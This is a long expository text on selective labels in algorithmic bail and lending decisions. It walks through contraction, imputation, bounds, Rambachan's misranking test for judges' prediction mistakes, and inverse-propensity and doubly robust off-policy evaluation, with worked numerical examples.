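Kleinberg and colleagues applied contraction to data on arrests in New York City from November 2008 to November 2013. Of about 1.46 million cases, 758,027 involved a decision about pretrial release. The researchers set some of these aside for a final test and analyzed the other 554,689. Under New York law, judges were supposed to consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court, so the researchers defined failure in their main analysis as a missed court date. Judges released 73.6% of defendants, and 15.2% of those released missed court.

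The researchers predicted this risk from age, the current charge and the criminal record. They used gradient-boosted decision trees, a method that adds up many small trees, each correcting errors from earlier ones. Judges released 48.5% of the 1% of defendants with the highest predicted risk. Of the riskiest 1% of released defendants, 56.3% then missed court.

Judges might have accepted that risk knowingly because they valued liberty highly. If so, a stricter judge should begin by jailing the riskiest people whom lenient judges release. Kleinberg and colleagues divided judges into fifths by leniency, comparing those who worked in the same courthouse in the same month and on the same day of the week. The most lenient fifth released 82.9% of defendants, and the next fifth released 6.6 percentage points fewer. The second fifth could have drawn all its extra detainees from the riskiest 12% of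 defendants, but only a third came from that group.

Jailing an extra 6.6% of defendants reduced missed court dates by 9.9%. Choosing the same number of people by predicted risk would have reduced them by 20.1%. Selecting by predicted risk could also have achieved the 9.9% reduction with only an extra 2.8% of defendants jailed.

This could be because the most lenient judges were unusually good at spotting risky people from facts outside the file. To check, the researchers trained a model only on defendants those judges had released. If the judges had this skill, the model would have predicted too few failures among people released by stricter judges, but its predictions were about right.

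The study's best-known figures come from a broader simulation in which the model ranks all defendants, including those the judges jailed. At the judges' own release rate, missed court dates fall by 24.7%. If the court instead accepts as many missed dates as before, the share of defendants in jail falls from 26.4% to 15.4%. Both figures are calculated as if judges followed the model completely.

The simulation also needs outcomes for jailed defendants whom the model would release. Kleinberg and colleagues assigned them the rate of missed court dates among released defendants with similar files, which is correct only if outcomes are missing at random. They then tried the worst case, in which everyone jailed by the most lenient judges would have missed court. The model still reduced missed dates by 14% or the number of people in jail by 19%, which are about 58% and 44% of the original reductions.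 The gains persist because most of them come from jailing high-risk people whom judges had released, and whose outcomes are therefore known.

The gains were smaller in a national dataset of 151,461 felony defendants in 40 large urban counties, at either 18.8% less crime or 24.5% less jailing. The dataset did not identify the judges, so the researchers could not use contraction, and these figures depend more on imputation.

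### What looks like noise

Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a model to predict the judges' decisions instead of the defendants' conduct. This imitator outperformed the judges, even though it used only the case file and they could also use what they noticed in the courtroom. If the second-most-lenient fifth of judges had chosen their extra detainees by the imitator's ranking, missed court dates would have fallen by 13.4% instead of 9.9%. Imitators trained on a single judge's cases also outperformed the judges, so the improvement doesn't come only from pooling many judges' opinions. The researchers conclude that things outside the file, such as a defendant's appearance or the judge's mood, mostly add noise to decisions.

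A copy of a judge's usual behaviour can be more consistent than the judge, because averaging removes influences that vary unpredictably between similar cases. It does not remove a steady influence such as blame, so an imitator of the exposed judge would apply the blame-driven threshold of 0.20 more consistently than the judge did.

What counts as noise also depends on which outcome the analyst measures. A judge might release a mother who is likely to miss court so that her children won't go into care. If she then misses court, the release looks like a lapse of judgement to an analyst who measures only court attendance, although the judge may have known the risk and thought it worth taking.

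### Checks for omitted payoffs

Every comparison in the New York study could be misleading because of omitted payoffs, such as the welfare of those children. A model could reduce missed court dates but do worse on something judges consider more important.

Judges might have been trying to prevent crime, even though state law did not require it. Kleinberg and colleagues found that using a model trained only to predict missed court dates to choose whom to release, at the judges' release rate, would also reduce rearrests by 11.1%, and rearrests for murder, rape or robbery by 13.3%. These risks are correlated strongly enough that, at least on average, judges could not have been accepting more missed court dates in exchange for less crime.

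The gains also did not come from jailing more minority defendants. Black and Hispanic people made up 88.9% of those jailed by the judges and 90.1% of those the model would jail. A version that had to match the judges' numbers for both groups kept almost all of the reduction in missed court dates. Limits on jail space did not explain the results either, since the results barely changed when the model had to match the city's release rate in every three-month period. Misjudging who could afford bail was not the judges' only error, because the riskiest 1% of people released without having to pay anything missed court 59.2% of the time.

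The files had no information on jobs or families, so Kleinberg and colleagues turned to a 1981 experiment in Philadelphia. Half of the 16 judges received guidelines based on predicted risk, and their decisions agreed with the guidelines more often than the other judges' did. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that judges who were already pursuing their aims as well as possible would have ignored the guidelines. This evidence is weak if judges fear blame. A judge can point to an official guideline when a release goes wrong, and so might follow it even while believing that the original decision was better.

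None of these checks measures blame itself. A later report from the UChicago Crime Lab (2024) tests whether New York judges make prediction mistakes, while treating their preferences as unknown.

### Filling the gap under different assumptions

Contraction avoids the missing outcomes, but a system that handles every case has to estimate them. Suppose the court in the contraction example wants to know what share of all defendants would fail if it released everyone. If we ignore the recorded facts to keep the arithmetic simple, the same two judges' totals give very different answers under different assumptions.

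| Method | Assumption | Failure rate if everyone is released |
|---|---|---|
| Imputation | Jailed defendants are like released ones | 9.7% |
| Extrapolation | The failure rate rises in a straight line with leniency | 10.6% |
| Instrumental-variable ratio | Judges' disagreements are unrelated to risk | 15% |
| Bounds | Both judges see similar defendants | 9% to 19% |

*Imputation.* The two judges released 1,700 people, and 165 failed. Imputation assigns the jailed defendants the same failure rate, 9.7%. In practice, analysts use a model to match people on their recorded facts. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) describes using such a model to check whether a policy treats groups fairly, since outcomes for accepted people alone can give a misleading answer. Imputation is reasonable when the decision-maker saw little beyond the file, as with an automated lender.

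*Extrapolation.* The failure rate among released defendants is 9.4% for the stricter judge, who releases 80%, and 10% for the lenient judge, who releases 90%. A straight line through those points reaches 10.6% at a release rate of 100%. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull developed this approach in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (2020). It in effect predicts the results of a "supremely lenient" judge who releases nearly everyone. They also fit curves, and they don't assume monotonicity. The choice of line or curve affects the estimate most when no judge comes close to releasing everyone.

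They applied the approach to a machine-learning risk model for New York City that used no data on race. When set to release 73% of defendants, the model recommended release 8 percentage points more often for white defendants than for Black defendants who would have behaved the same way. A rule like Kleinberg and colleagues', which jails about the same racial mix of people as the judges did, can therefore still discriminate.

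*Instrumental variables.* The lenient judge has 100 more releases and 15 more failures than the stricter one, a ratio of 15%. In an examiner design, this is the failure rate of marginal cases. Chen and colleagues prove that it is also the rate for everyone with the same file if the extra leniency is unrelated to any risk that the file omits. A rate of 15% means 150 failures per 1,000 defendants. The lenient judge's releases account for 90, so 60 of the 100 people he jailed would have had to fail if released. The average defendant is as risky as the marginal one only if the jailed group's failure rate is exactly 60%. Chen and colleagues consider the conditions for an exact answer overly strong.

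If none of the lenient judge's 100 jailed defendants would have failed, total failures are 90 per 1,000 defendants. If all of them would have, the total is 190. The same calculation for the stricter judge gives 75 to 275. Because the judges saw similar people, the true rate must fall within both ranges, so it lies between 9% and 19%, apart from sampling error. Chen and colleagues calculate such bounds for each combination of recorded facts, then train a model to keep its worst possible error rate low.

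A range can be enough to reject a bad rule. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, study the fairness–accuracy frontier, the set of algorithms for which no alternative could reduce one group's errors, or the disparity between groups, without making something else worse. For certain measures of accuracy and fairness, they can test whether an existing yes-or-no algorithm could be on the frontier under at least one possible set of missing outcomes. If not, they construct a single replacement that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are.

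The lenient judge's files show why this is possible. Of 1,000 defendants, 810 went free and did not fail. Jailing everyone would therefore be wrong for at least 810 defendants, while releasing everyone would be wrong for at most 190. Liu and colleagues also assume that outcomes are missing at random, which lets them locate the whole frontier for any measure of error. Their October 2026 draft is preliminary, and applications to real data are still under way.

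### When the experts agree

All these methods have trouble with defendants whom every judge would jail, because they have no similar released defendants to learn from. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) warns that standard corrections for selection often fail even when the file contains everything the judges saw. It proposes that when experts consistently refuse a certain kind of case, the developer fill in the missing outcomes as failures and train on them along with the real outcomes.

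This works when experts agree because of what they know. Emergency doctors know without a trial that sending home a patient who is having a heart attack is dangerous, but a model trained only on patients who were sent home might never learn it. A follow-up, *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021), tested the idea in simulations, including some in which the experts shared a bias. The method beat the alternatives in most cases.

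Experts can also agree because they face the same incentive. Suppose every judge in a court fears the headlines that follow when someone with an old sex offence commits a new crime. Fifty such defendants come before the court, each with a 22% risk of failure if released. The judges would otherwise release anyone with a risk below 30%, but fear of blame lowers their threshold for these defendants to 20%, so they jail all fifty. About 11 would have failed if released. A developer who assumes the judges agree because they know the outcome would record all 50 as failures, and a model trained on those records would learn to predict certain failure for defendants with an old sex offence.

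This is worse than imitating the judges, because an imitator's output can at least be recognised as a prediction of what judges do. Here, the judges' incentives have made the model wrong about the defendants themselves. If the court later sets the threshold to 0.30 or 0.60, the model will still recommend jail for all fifty.

The original proposal, *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, addresses this difficulty in part by recommending training on agreement when there is reason to think it comes from expertise, and otherwise using it only to evaluate models. But unanimous decisions look the same in the record whatever caused them. To tell the causes apart, an analyst could look for a court where judges don't face the same publicity, or persuade a court to release a few of these defendants at random.

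Another option is to ask experts what they believe would have happened. After a cardiac arrest, doctors may withdraw life support from a patient they expect never to recover, and the patient's death then seems to confirm the forecast. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) describes the usual statistical corrections as hard to justify here, because the prognosis that the model is meant to help with is also the reason the outcome is missing. It uses experts' judgements of how such patients would have fared with continued life support. Experts reviewing an old case don't need to free a bed or worry about a lawsuit, so this approach could remove some incentives, but the judgements would still reflect any mistaken belief that the whole profession shares.

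### The objective and the recorded outcome

Even with a complete set of outcomes, a court would still have to decide how to weigh them. In the New York simulation, a court could have 24.7% fewer missed court dates, 42% fewer people in jail, or some of each. Kleinberg and colleagues avoid choosing by showing that the model can improve on the judges in either direction. A court that adopts the model has to choose, and it can't learn from the estimated outcomes how many missed court dates are worth a month of someone's liberty.

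The court also has to decide which outcome to predict. The model trained on missed court dates would reduce rearrests for murder, rape and robbery by 13.3%, but one trained on those crimes would reduce them by 57.3%. Measures of accuracy also involve value judgements. Counting every wrong decision equally, as in the comparison of 810 errors with 190, treats jailing a harmless person and releasing someone who fails as equally bad. In the bail formula, this corresponds to a threshold of 0.50, which neither judge in that example wanted.

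The corrections also accept the recorded outcome as given, even though institutions help produce it. An arrest depends on where police patrol as well as on who commits crimes. A missed hearing may depend on whether the court sent a reminder, or on whether the clerk excused a defendant who came an hour late. Judges assessed on missed hearings would also have a reason to excuse more of the latecomers they had released.

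Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023) show in *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* that errors in measuring an outcome can depend on the decision itself. They reanalysed data on the American health programme whose software used medical costs as a stand-in for need. Among patients outside the programme, 37% of those without high need had high costs, and 39% of those with high need did not. Among enrolled patients, these rates were 64% and 13%. A likely reason is that enrolled patients received closer supervision, which costs money.

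If α is the share of low-need patients with high costs and β the share of high-need patients without them, then

share with high costs = (1 − β) × share with high need + α × (1 − share with high need).

Suppose 30% of patients in each group have high need. Then 44% of patients outside the programme and 71% of those in it will have high costs. A model that treats high costs as high need would estimate that the programme makes people sicker.

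Guerdan and colleagues correct for this by solving the equation for the share with high need, separately for each decision. The analyst has to know α and β, or estimate them with further assumptions, for example that some patients almost certainly have high need and others almost certainly don't. The correction also requires that nothing outside the file influenced both enrolment and health, so a doctor who enrolled patients because they looked unwell would undermine it.

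## Testing for mistakes when the decision-maker's preferences are unknown

Kleinberg and colleagues evaluated New York's judges by missed court dates, then checked whether the judges might have had other aims. In *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (2024), the economist Ashesh Rambachan instead leaves open how much a judge dislikes each kind of error and tests whether any weighting of those errors could justify the recorded decisions. If none could, the judge must have misjudged the risks, and a developer has a reason not to copy those decisions.

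### What counts as a mistake

The judge in the model sees the file and perhaps other things, such as the defendant's manner in court. From all this the judge predicts the chance p that the defendant will miss court if released. Let a be the cost of jailing someone who would have appeared, and m the cost of releasing someone who then misses court. Release has an expected cost of pm and detention has an expected cost of (1 − p)a, so the judge releases when

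p ≤ a/(a + m).

Setting a = D and m = C + B − D in this formula gives the earlier bail threshold, D/(C + B).

The analyst knows neither the costs nor what the judge noticed in court. But to count as accurate, the judge's predictions for defendants with identical files must average out to the share who would fail. The judge can predict a 10% chance of failure for one defendant and 50% for another with the same file, as long as the average is right. Because of selective labels, the analyst knows the true share only within a range, so any average inside that range counts as accurate.

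Rambachan defines a systematic prediction mistake as a pattern of decisions that could not be optimal under accurate beliefs, whatever private information the decision-maker had and whichever costs from a stated class applied. An analyst who widens that class to include more unusual preferences will therefore find fewer mistakes.

### Why the record alone cannot convict a judge

Suppose a judge releases 60% of defendants who have never missed a court date and 50% of those who have missed several. Of those released, 5% of the first group and 40% of the second fail to appear in court. This looks like poor judgement, but the judge has two possible defences.

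The judge might apply a threshold of 10% to people with clean histories and 50% to everyone else. That would be odd, but nothing in the data contradicts it. Or he might apply 50% to everyone and have learned in the courtroom that each person with a clean history whom he jailed was about to leave the country.

Rambachan proves that these defences always work unless the analyst rules them out. If every recorded characteristic may affect the decision-maker's preferences, any pattern of decisions is consistent with accurate beliefs, provided that, among defendants with the same recorded characteristics, those jailed could have been at least as risky as those released. If the missing outcomes may take any value, any pattern is consistent with accurate beliefs even when no characteristic affects preferences. Both results hold even if the analyst measures the right outcome.

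### The misranking test

To make the theory testable, the analyst has to restrict both the costs and the missing outcomes.

The restriction on costs is an exclusion restriction, meaning that certain recorded characteristics may change the judge's predictions but not the costs. For instance, a history of missed court dates makes another missed date more likely but no worse. Rambachan (2022), an earlier version of the same paper, offers three ways to defend the choice of characteristics. The analyst can follow earlier research, appeal to legal or social rules about what ought to matter, or repeat the test under several restrictions. The appeal to rules needs care because a judge may give weight to something the law requires him to ignore.

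Random assignment limits the missing outcomes. Suppose the judge's more lenient colleagues see similar defendants.

| Per 100 defendants of each kind | Never missed court | Missed court several times |
|---|---|---|
| This judge releases | 60 | 50 |
| Of those, fail | 3 (5%) | 20 (40%) |
| Lenient colleagues release | 90 | 70 |
| Of those, fail | 5 | 30 |
| Most who could fail if all went free | 15 | 60 |
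| Most who could fail among those this judge jails | 12 of 40 (30%) | 40 of 50 (80%) |

The ceiling of 15 comes from counting all 10 people the colleagues jailed as failures, as in the earlier bounds. Three of the defendants this judge released failed, so at most 12 of the 40 he jailed would have failed if released.

The judge released only people whose risk he placed at or below his threshold, whatever he noticed in court, so their average risk cannot exceed it. The 40% risk among released defendants with several missed dates therefore means that his threshold was at least 40%. He jailed only people he placed at or above the threshold, so the 30% risk among jailed defendants with clean histories means that it was at most 30%. No single threshold satisfies both conditions. If he swapped some people at random between these two groups, he could expect fewer failures with the same number in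 jail.

Rambachan shows that, for costs of this form, checking for such misrankings is a complete test, meaning that if there are none, some threshold and some private information would explain the decisions. The argument uses only counts of releases and failures, so it doesn't require monotonicity, and judges can differ in skill as well as severity. It also doesn't require extrapolating to a hypothetical judge who releases everyone.

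If the analyst instead allows the judge's preferences to depend on a history of missed dates, the contradiction disappears. The threshold can then be anywhere from 5% to 30% for clean histories and from 40% to 80% for the others. The analyst can't learn anything more about the judge's preferences from the data.

### Judges in New York City

Rambachan applied the test to the New York arrests that Kleinberg and colleagues had studied, concentrating on the 25 judges with the most cases, each of whom had heard at least 5,000. That is too few to compare cases within every combination of recorded facts, because reducing those facts to yes-or-no items produces 134,062 combinations, with about four cases in each across all judges. He therefore trained a model on defendants whom other judges had released and used it to sort cases into tenths by predicted risk of missing court. The test compares the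 people each judge released from the riskier half with the people the same judge jailed from the safer half.

| Characteristics that may affect the costs | Judges failing the test | After correction for testing 25 judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 24% |
| Race | 48% | 24% |
| Race and age | 48% | 20% |
| Race and felony charge | 56% | 32% |

The correction guards against false alarms, which become likely when an analyst runs 25 tests. The lowest corrected figure, five judges out of 25, gives the main result that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes. Even open discrimination by race and age could not explain those judges' decisions if their beliefs were accurate. Allowing more preferences should only make decisions easier to explain, so the rise to 32% probably comes from the sorting, since smaller groups can expose misrankings that average out in larger ones.

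The choice of outcome matters more. Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, the Crime Lab report mentioned earlier, found that at least 64% of judges fail the test if the outcome is any misconduct (a missed court date or a new arrest). The figure is at least 20% when the analysis allows for judges weighing missed dates, non-violent arrests and violent arrests differently. A judge who worries mainly about violence can look mistaken to an analyst who counts a shoplifting arrest as equally bad. The published abstract keeps the 20% figure but describes the mistakes as about "misconduct risk", whereas the 2022 abstract referred to failure to appear.

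For every judge who failed the test before the correction, the largest misranking involved the safest or riskiest fifth of defendants. These judges acted as if risk varied less than it does. Rambachan illustrates this underreaction with two defendants whose true risks of failure are 20% and 80%, and a judge who believes they are one-third and two-thirds. The true odds of failure differ by a factor of 16, but the judge believes they differ by a factor of four.

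Judges passed the test when Rambachan and Ludwig restricted it to the middle of the risk distribution. This is weaker evidence of good judgement than it may seem, because defendants in the middle have similar risks. A judge can rank them badly without any released group's failure rate exceeding the upper bound for a jailed group.

### Replacing the judges

The test doesn't specify how much weight to give each kind of mistake, so a policymaker who wants to replace judges with an algorithm has to choose the weights. Rambachan sets the weight on releasing someone who misses court to 1 and varies the weight on detaining someone needlessly. For each value, the algorithm releases defendants whose estimated risk is low enough. He then compares the algorithm with the judges on worst-case welfare, the lower end of a 95% confidence interval that accounts for the missing outcomes.

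For judges who failed the test, replacing only their decisions on the safest fifth and riskiest fifth of defendants with the algorithm's never lowered worst-case welfare and sometimes raised it by 20%. Replacing all their decisions also helped for most of the weights a policymaker might give to a needless detention. But for weights between 0.3 and 0.8, which imply release thresholds between 23% and 44%, full replacement made no improvement or did harm. Rambachan suggests that judges may have weighed the two errors much as a policymaker in that range would, and that on ordinary cases they had useful information the algorithm lacked. Across the settings he tried, full replacement lowered worst-case welfare by up to 25%.

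The percentages come from the 2022 version, and the published article's findings point in the same direction. According to its abstract, replacing judges where they make systematic mistakes "dominates the status quo". Rambachan concludes that full replacement "has ambiguous effects that depend on the policy maker's objective", as quoted in the Courthouse News article *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*.

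An algorithm that "dominates" a judge because its worst case is better could still do worse than the judge in reality, because the two worst cases can assume different values for the same unknown number. Of the 40 jailed defendants who had never missed court, between 2 and 12 would have failed, since the colleagues saw five failures and this judge saw three. An algorithm that released everyone with a clean history would do worst if the number were 12. The judge's decisions would look worst if it were 2, because he would then have jailed 38 people needlessly.

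### How the test classifies blame

A judge who predicts every risk perfectly can still fail this test. The earlier judge, who fears headlines only about defendants with an old sex offence, jails those defendants when their risk exceeds 20% and all others when it exceeds 30%. He therefore jails a group with the old offence whose risk is 22% and releases a group without it whose risk is 28%. From his colleagues' releases, the analyst works out that at most 25% of the jailed group would have failed, which is lower than the released group's 28%.

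| Analyst's assumption about the old offence | Result | Reported explanation |
|---|---|---|
| It affects only predictions | 28% exceeds 25%, so the judge fails | The judge misjudges risk |
| It may also affect costs | Each group has its own threshold, so the judge passes | The judge prefers to be strict with these defendants |

Both explanations are wrong. The judge knows the risks and, without the newspapers, would use 0.30 for everybody. Someone who makes the first assumption would misread the effect of the newspapers as a mistake, and someone who makes the second would misread it as a preference. A developer who built a system on the preferences inferred under the second assumption would make it treat the judge's fear of headlines as one of the judge's values.

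A wrong diagnosis can still lead to a better policy. An algorithm that corrected the supposed mistake by using the old offence only to predict risk would treat the two groups as the judge privately wants to. But courses on risk assessment would not change the decisions of a judge who already knows the risks. And if the judge was strict because he thought new crimes by these defendants would do more harm, the algorithm would override a value he really holds.

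As with the outcome test, blame that falls equally on every release doesn't show up at all, because the judge passes under either assumption.

Judges' fear of blame may explain some of the New York results. Rambachan and Ludwig point out that an unrecorded fact, such as a defendant's family circumstances, threatens their conclusions if it makes the defendant riskier and also makes detention seem worse for other reasons, or does the reverse on both counts. Press attention could easily have this effect. A man accused of a notorious assault may never have missed a court date, while a habitual shoplifter may have missed a dozen. A judge who fears headlines will be tempted to jail the first and release the second, and will then seem to underreact to the risk of non-appearance.

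The judges' errors roughly fit this pattern. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, describes Kleinberg and colleagues' finding that judges were most likely to release high-risk people facing minor charges, and treated low-risk people as dangerous when the charge was serious. The review mentions the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's suggestion that the current charge is simply what comes to mind most readily. Judges trying to avoid blame would be expected to make the same errors.

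The checks rule out some versions of the blame explanation. If blame depended only on whether the charge was a felony, judges should have passed once Rambachan let felony charges affect the costs, but 32% still failed. Giving violent arrests their own cost likewise allows for blame that depends only on the type of new crime. However, the checks don't rule out blame that depends on press interest, because "felony" covers many charges that no reporter would notice, and press interest can depend on the victim or on the defendant's past.

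Incentives can also cause real mistakes. Rambachan notes that underreaction may be a sign of inattention. If judges neglect the case file because they face no consequences for needless detentions, the test would correctly detect a prediction mistake, even though the institution's incentives produced it. The test would not detect low effort if the judge only fails to ask questions in court, because the model allows for judges with no private information.

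### Evidence that would separate the explanations

To choose between these readings, an analyst needs information about the court that isn't in the decision record. Two kinds of evidence would be especially useful for the defendants with an old sex offence and a true risk of 22%.

| | Mistaken prediction | The judge's own preference | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk the judge states in confidence | Above 30% | About 22% | About 22% |
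| Decision if only the judge can see the old offence | Jail | Jail | Release |

The risk estimates have to be confidential, because a judge who expects critics to read them has a reason to give a high estimate for anyone he jails. For the second comparison, the analyst needs to know which parts of a criminal record the court seals and whether reporters can find them by other means. If judges are equally strict about sealed and public offences, fear of the press is a poor explanation for their strictness, although a judge might still worry about colleagues or supervisors who can see the sealed file.

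News archives and complaint records would help show which releases lead to criticism of the judge. Suppose newspapers cover new crimes by people with old sex offence convictions but ignore those by people with old robbery convictions. If a judge is much stricter with the first group than their predicted risk warrants, but not with the second, the judge may be trying to avoid blame. The comparison isn't conclusive, because judges may share the public's view that sex offences are worse.

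Whose preferences count is a separate question, which depends on the court's legal mandate. New York law allowed judges to consider only the risk of non-appearance, so extra strictness about an old offence was not part of the institution's stated aim, whether it came from error, personal belief or fear. In a state where judges must by law weigh danger to the public, the same strictness could be partly what the legislature intended, and an analyst who left the offence out of the judge's assumed preferences would be testing the judge against the wrong law.

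## Estimating how a different decision rule would have performed

A court that suspects fear of bad press has distorted its judges' decisions might consider a different rule for releasing defendants. Testing the rule on them could be slow or dangerous, so analysts often use past cases to estimate how it would have performed. Economists call this counterfactual evaluation. Machine-learning researchers call it off-policy evaluation because the data come from a different policy (their word for a decision rule) than the one being evaluated.

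### Weighting the cases that fit the rule

At an invented lender loosely based on the British company, examiners approve a random half of applicants with steady incomes and a random quarter of those with volatile incomes. An examiner earns a £10 bonus for each loan but loses £25 if the borrower defaults early. The lender wants long-run profit, which can be high even after an early default.

| Applicant | Income | Chance of approval | Decision | Examiner's bonus | Long-run profit |
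|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Steady | 50% | Approve | £10 | £100 |
| 2 | Steady | 50% | Approve | £10 | £60 |
| 3 | Steady | 50% | Refuse | £0 | £0 |
| 4 | Steady | 50% | Refuse | £0 | £0 |
| 5 | Volatile | 25% | Approve | −£15 | £250 |
| 6 | Volatile | 25% | Approve | £10 | £150 |
| 7 | Volatile | 25% | Refuse | £0 | £0 |
| 8 | Volatile | 25% | Refuse | £0 | £0 |

The lender has enough money to lend to half its applicants. The steady rule would approve everyone with a steady income and nobody else, and the volatile rule would do the reverse. The inverse-propensity estimate of a rule's average result is

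V = (1/n) Σ (M_i/e_i) × r_i.

Here n is the number of cases and r_i is the result of case i. M_i is 1 if the examiner made the decision the rule would have made, and 0 otherwise, so it drops cases whose results came from a different decision. The propensity e_i is the chance that a case like case i would get the decision that case i got. Dividing by e_i makes up for the dropped cases. An approved applicant with a volatile income had a one in four chance of approval, so she counts four times, once for herself and three times for similar people whom the examiners refused.

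For long-run profit, the volatile rule scores (4 × 250 + 4 × 150)/8 = £200 per applicant, and the steady rule scores (2 × 100 + 2 × 60)/8 = £40.

The £200 estimate is probably too high. With a 25% chance of approval, we would expect one of the four volatile applicants to get a loan, but two did. Each of those two counts four times, so they represent eight applicants in the estimate instead of four. Such luck averages out over many cases, but it can badly distort an estimate from a small record, especially when some propensities are low.

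### Adding a prediction

The doubly robust estimate reduces this problem by adding a model that predicts results:

V = (1/n) Σ [q_i + (M_i/e_i) × (r_i − q_i)].

Here q_i is the result the model predicts for case i under the rule's decision. Suppose the model predicts a profit of £180 from a volatile applicant's loan, £70 from a steady applicant's loan, and nothing from a refusal. The first term is the average prediction over all the cases, which is 4 × 180/8 = £90 for the volatile rule. The second term corrects this average using the cases with known results. The prediction was £70 too low for applicant 5 and £30 too high for applicant 6, so the correction is (4 × 70 − 4 × 30)/8 = £20, and the estimate is £110. The extra approval now distorts the estimate less, because each approved applicant contributes only the model's error rather than the whole profit.

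The name refers to the two ways the estimate can be right. If the propensities are correct, the weighted errors represent everyone's errors, so the second term removes any bias in the model. If the model is correct on average, its errors cancel out, and wrong propensities don't bias the estimate. For example, if the model had predicted £200 for each volatile applicant, the errors would have been +£50 and −£50, and the estimate would have been £100 whatever the weight. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) applies an estimator of this type to bail decisions. In its analysis, the remaining bias depends on the product of the errors in the propensities and the errors in the models, so it is much smaller than either when both are small, but the estimate can be badly wrong when both are large.

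### Changing the objective

The lender can instead score the same two rules by the examiners' bonus. Suppose the model predicts a bonus of £8 for each loan to a steady applicant and −£2 for each loan to a volatile one.

| | Bonus, inverse-propensity | Bonus, doubly robust | Profit, inverse-propensity | Profit, doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady rule | £5.00 | £5.00 | £40 | £40 |
| Volatile rule | −£2.50 | −£1.50 | £200 | £110 |

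The steady rule scores higher when r is the bonus, and the volatile rule scores higher when r is profit. Both comparisons use the same applicants, decisions and weights. Only r and the predictions of it differ, and the analyst has to choose r before calculating. Data on more applicants would make the estimates more precise but would not show whether to use the bonus or profit. A regulator concerned about borrowers' debts would need a third measure, which the lender may not record.

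Counterfactual evaluation can show how well a decision rule serves intended preferences once somebody has written them down, but it can't discover those preferences. If the analyst scores rules by the same measure that distorted the recorded decisions, the evaluation can just as easily lead them to choose a rule that reproduces the distortion.

### What the record must contain

Both formulas require overlap, which means that in each kind of case, decision-makers must sometimes have made the decision the new rule calls for. If examiners had never lent to anyone with a volatile income, there would be no results for evaluating a rule that does. The doubly robust formula would still produce a number, but it would come entirely from a model trained on other applicants. Low propensities also make the estimates less reliable, since an applicant with a 1% chance of approval counts as a hundred applicants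 if she gets a loan.

Strong incentives can eliminate overlap in the cases where they matter most. If the penalty for early default were so high that every examiner refused volatile applicants, the lender would have no record of the profit it was missing.

The formulas also require that no unrecorded fact influences both the decision and the result. An incentive that affects only the decision does not bias the estimate. An examiner who approves more freely on the last day of the month to reach a target even adds useful variation, as long as that day's applicants are like any others. But if examiners approve volatile applicants mainly when they bring a letter from a seasonal employer, the letter is unrecorded, and those applicants make the best customers, then the results for applicants 5 and 6 would be a poor guide to those for 7 and 8, and the estimate would overstate the volatile rule's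 profit.

Sensitivity analysis calculates how strong such an influence would have to be to change the conclusion. The approved volatile applicants yielded £200 on average. Suppose the refused ones would have averaged k times as much. With a quarter of the group approved, the group's average is 0.25 × 200 + 0.75 × 200k, or 50 + 150k. Volatile applicants make up half of all applicants, so the volatile rule earns 25 + 75k per applicant. That is £100 if k is 1 and £40, the same as the steady rule, if k is 0.2. The volatile rule therefore remains better unless refused volatile applicants would have yielded less than a fifth as much as approved ones (assuming that examiners had no such insight into steady applicants). It isn't possible to estimate k from the data, but someone who knows how examiners work may be able to judge whether 0.2 is plausible. Other versions of the analysis assume a limit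 on how much the hidden fact could change the odds of approval.

### Judges who override an algorithm

Bail judges often act on facts outside the file, so Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, rely on random assignment of judges. Their data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020 in a large mid-Atlantic city where judges see a risk score and a recommendation before deciding. Judges released 54% of the defendants whom the algorithm recommended jailing and jailed 12% of those it recommended releasing.

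A judge may override the algorithm because she wants to release more people, or because she disagrees about who is risky. Comparing her failure rate with that of the algorithm's recommendations would not separate these reasons, since a judge who releases more people will usually release riskier ones. Angelova and colleagues instead compare each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate, an approach that builds on contraction. For a judge who releases 90% of defendants, they estimate what share of the 90% with the lowest risk scores would miss court or be rearrested. A judge who ranks defendants exactly as the algorithm does will match that failure rate however lenient she is, so a better or worse rate reflects how she ranks them.

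Angelova and colleagues lack outcomes for people whom the algorithm would release but the judge jailed. As in the earlier work, they estimate these outcomes by extrapolating to a "supremely lenient" judge, and they repeat the calculation at many risk-score cut-offs. The estimated failure rate is 13.8% if the court releases only the defendants recommended for release (a little over 80% of the total) and 14.7% if it releases everyone. Releasing any share of defendants at random would also give 14.7%.

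| Compared at the same release rate | Share of judges | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Worse than the algorithm | 90% | 6.1 points |
| Worse than random release | 69% | 14.1 points |
| Better than the algorithm | 10% | 6.1 points |

On average, judges' overrides raised the failure rate by 2.4 percentage points. The 95% interval for the share of judges who did worse than random runs from about 41% to 97%, and the interval for the share who beat the algorithm includes zero. However, judges who did relatively well in the first half of their cases tended to do so in the second half, so the differences between them are not just luck. The results also depend on random assignment, since simple bounds that ignore it would put the share of judges doing worse than the algorithm between 0% and 98%. When the researchers extrapolated only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best case for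 the judges beyond that, the share was still at least 87%.

Angelova and colleagues note that the court could lower its failure rate, which was 15.9% among released defendants, by releasing everyone. But failures would rise from about 13 to 15 per 100 defendants, because the court would also release the 17% it now jails.

The comparison needs an objective, just as the lender's did. Angelova and colleagues use pretrial misconduct, the only thing the law in that city allows judges to consider. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its social cost, the result barely changed, and 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm. If a judge cares about something else, the researchers can still conclude that she falls short of her legal mandate, but not that she misjudges risk.

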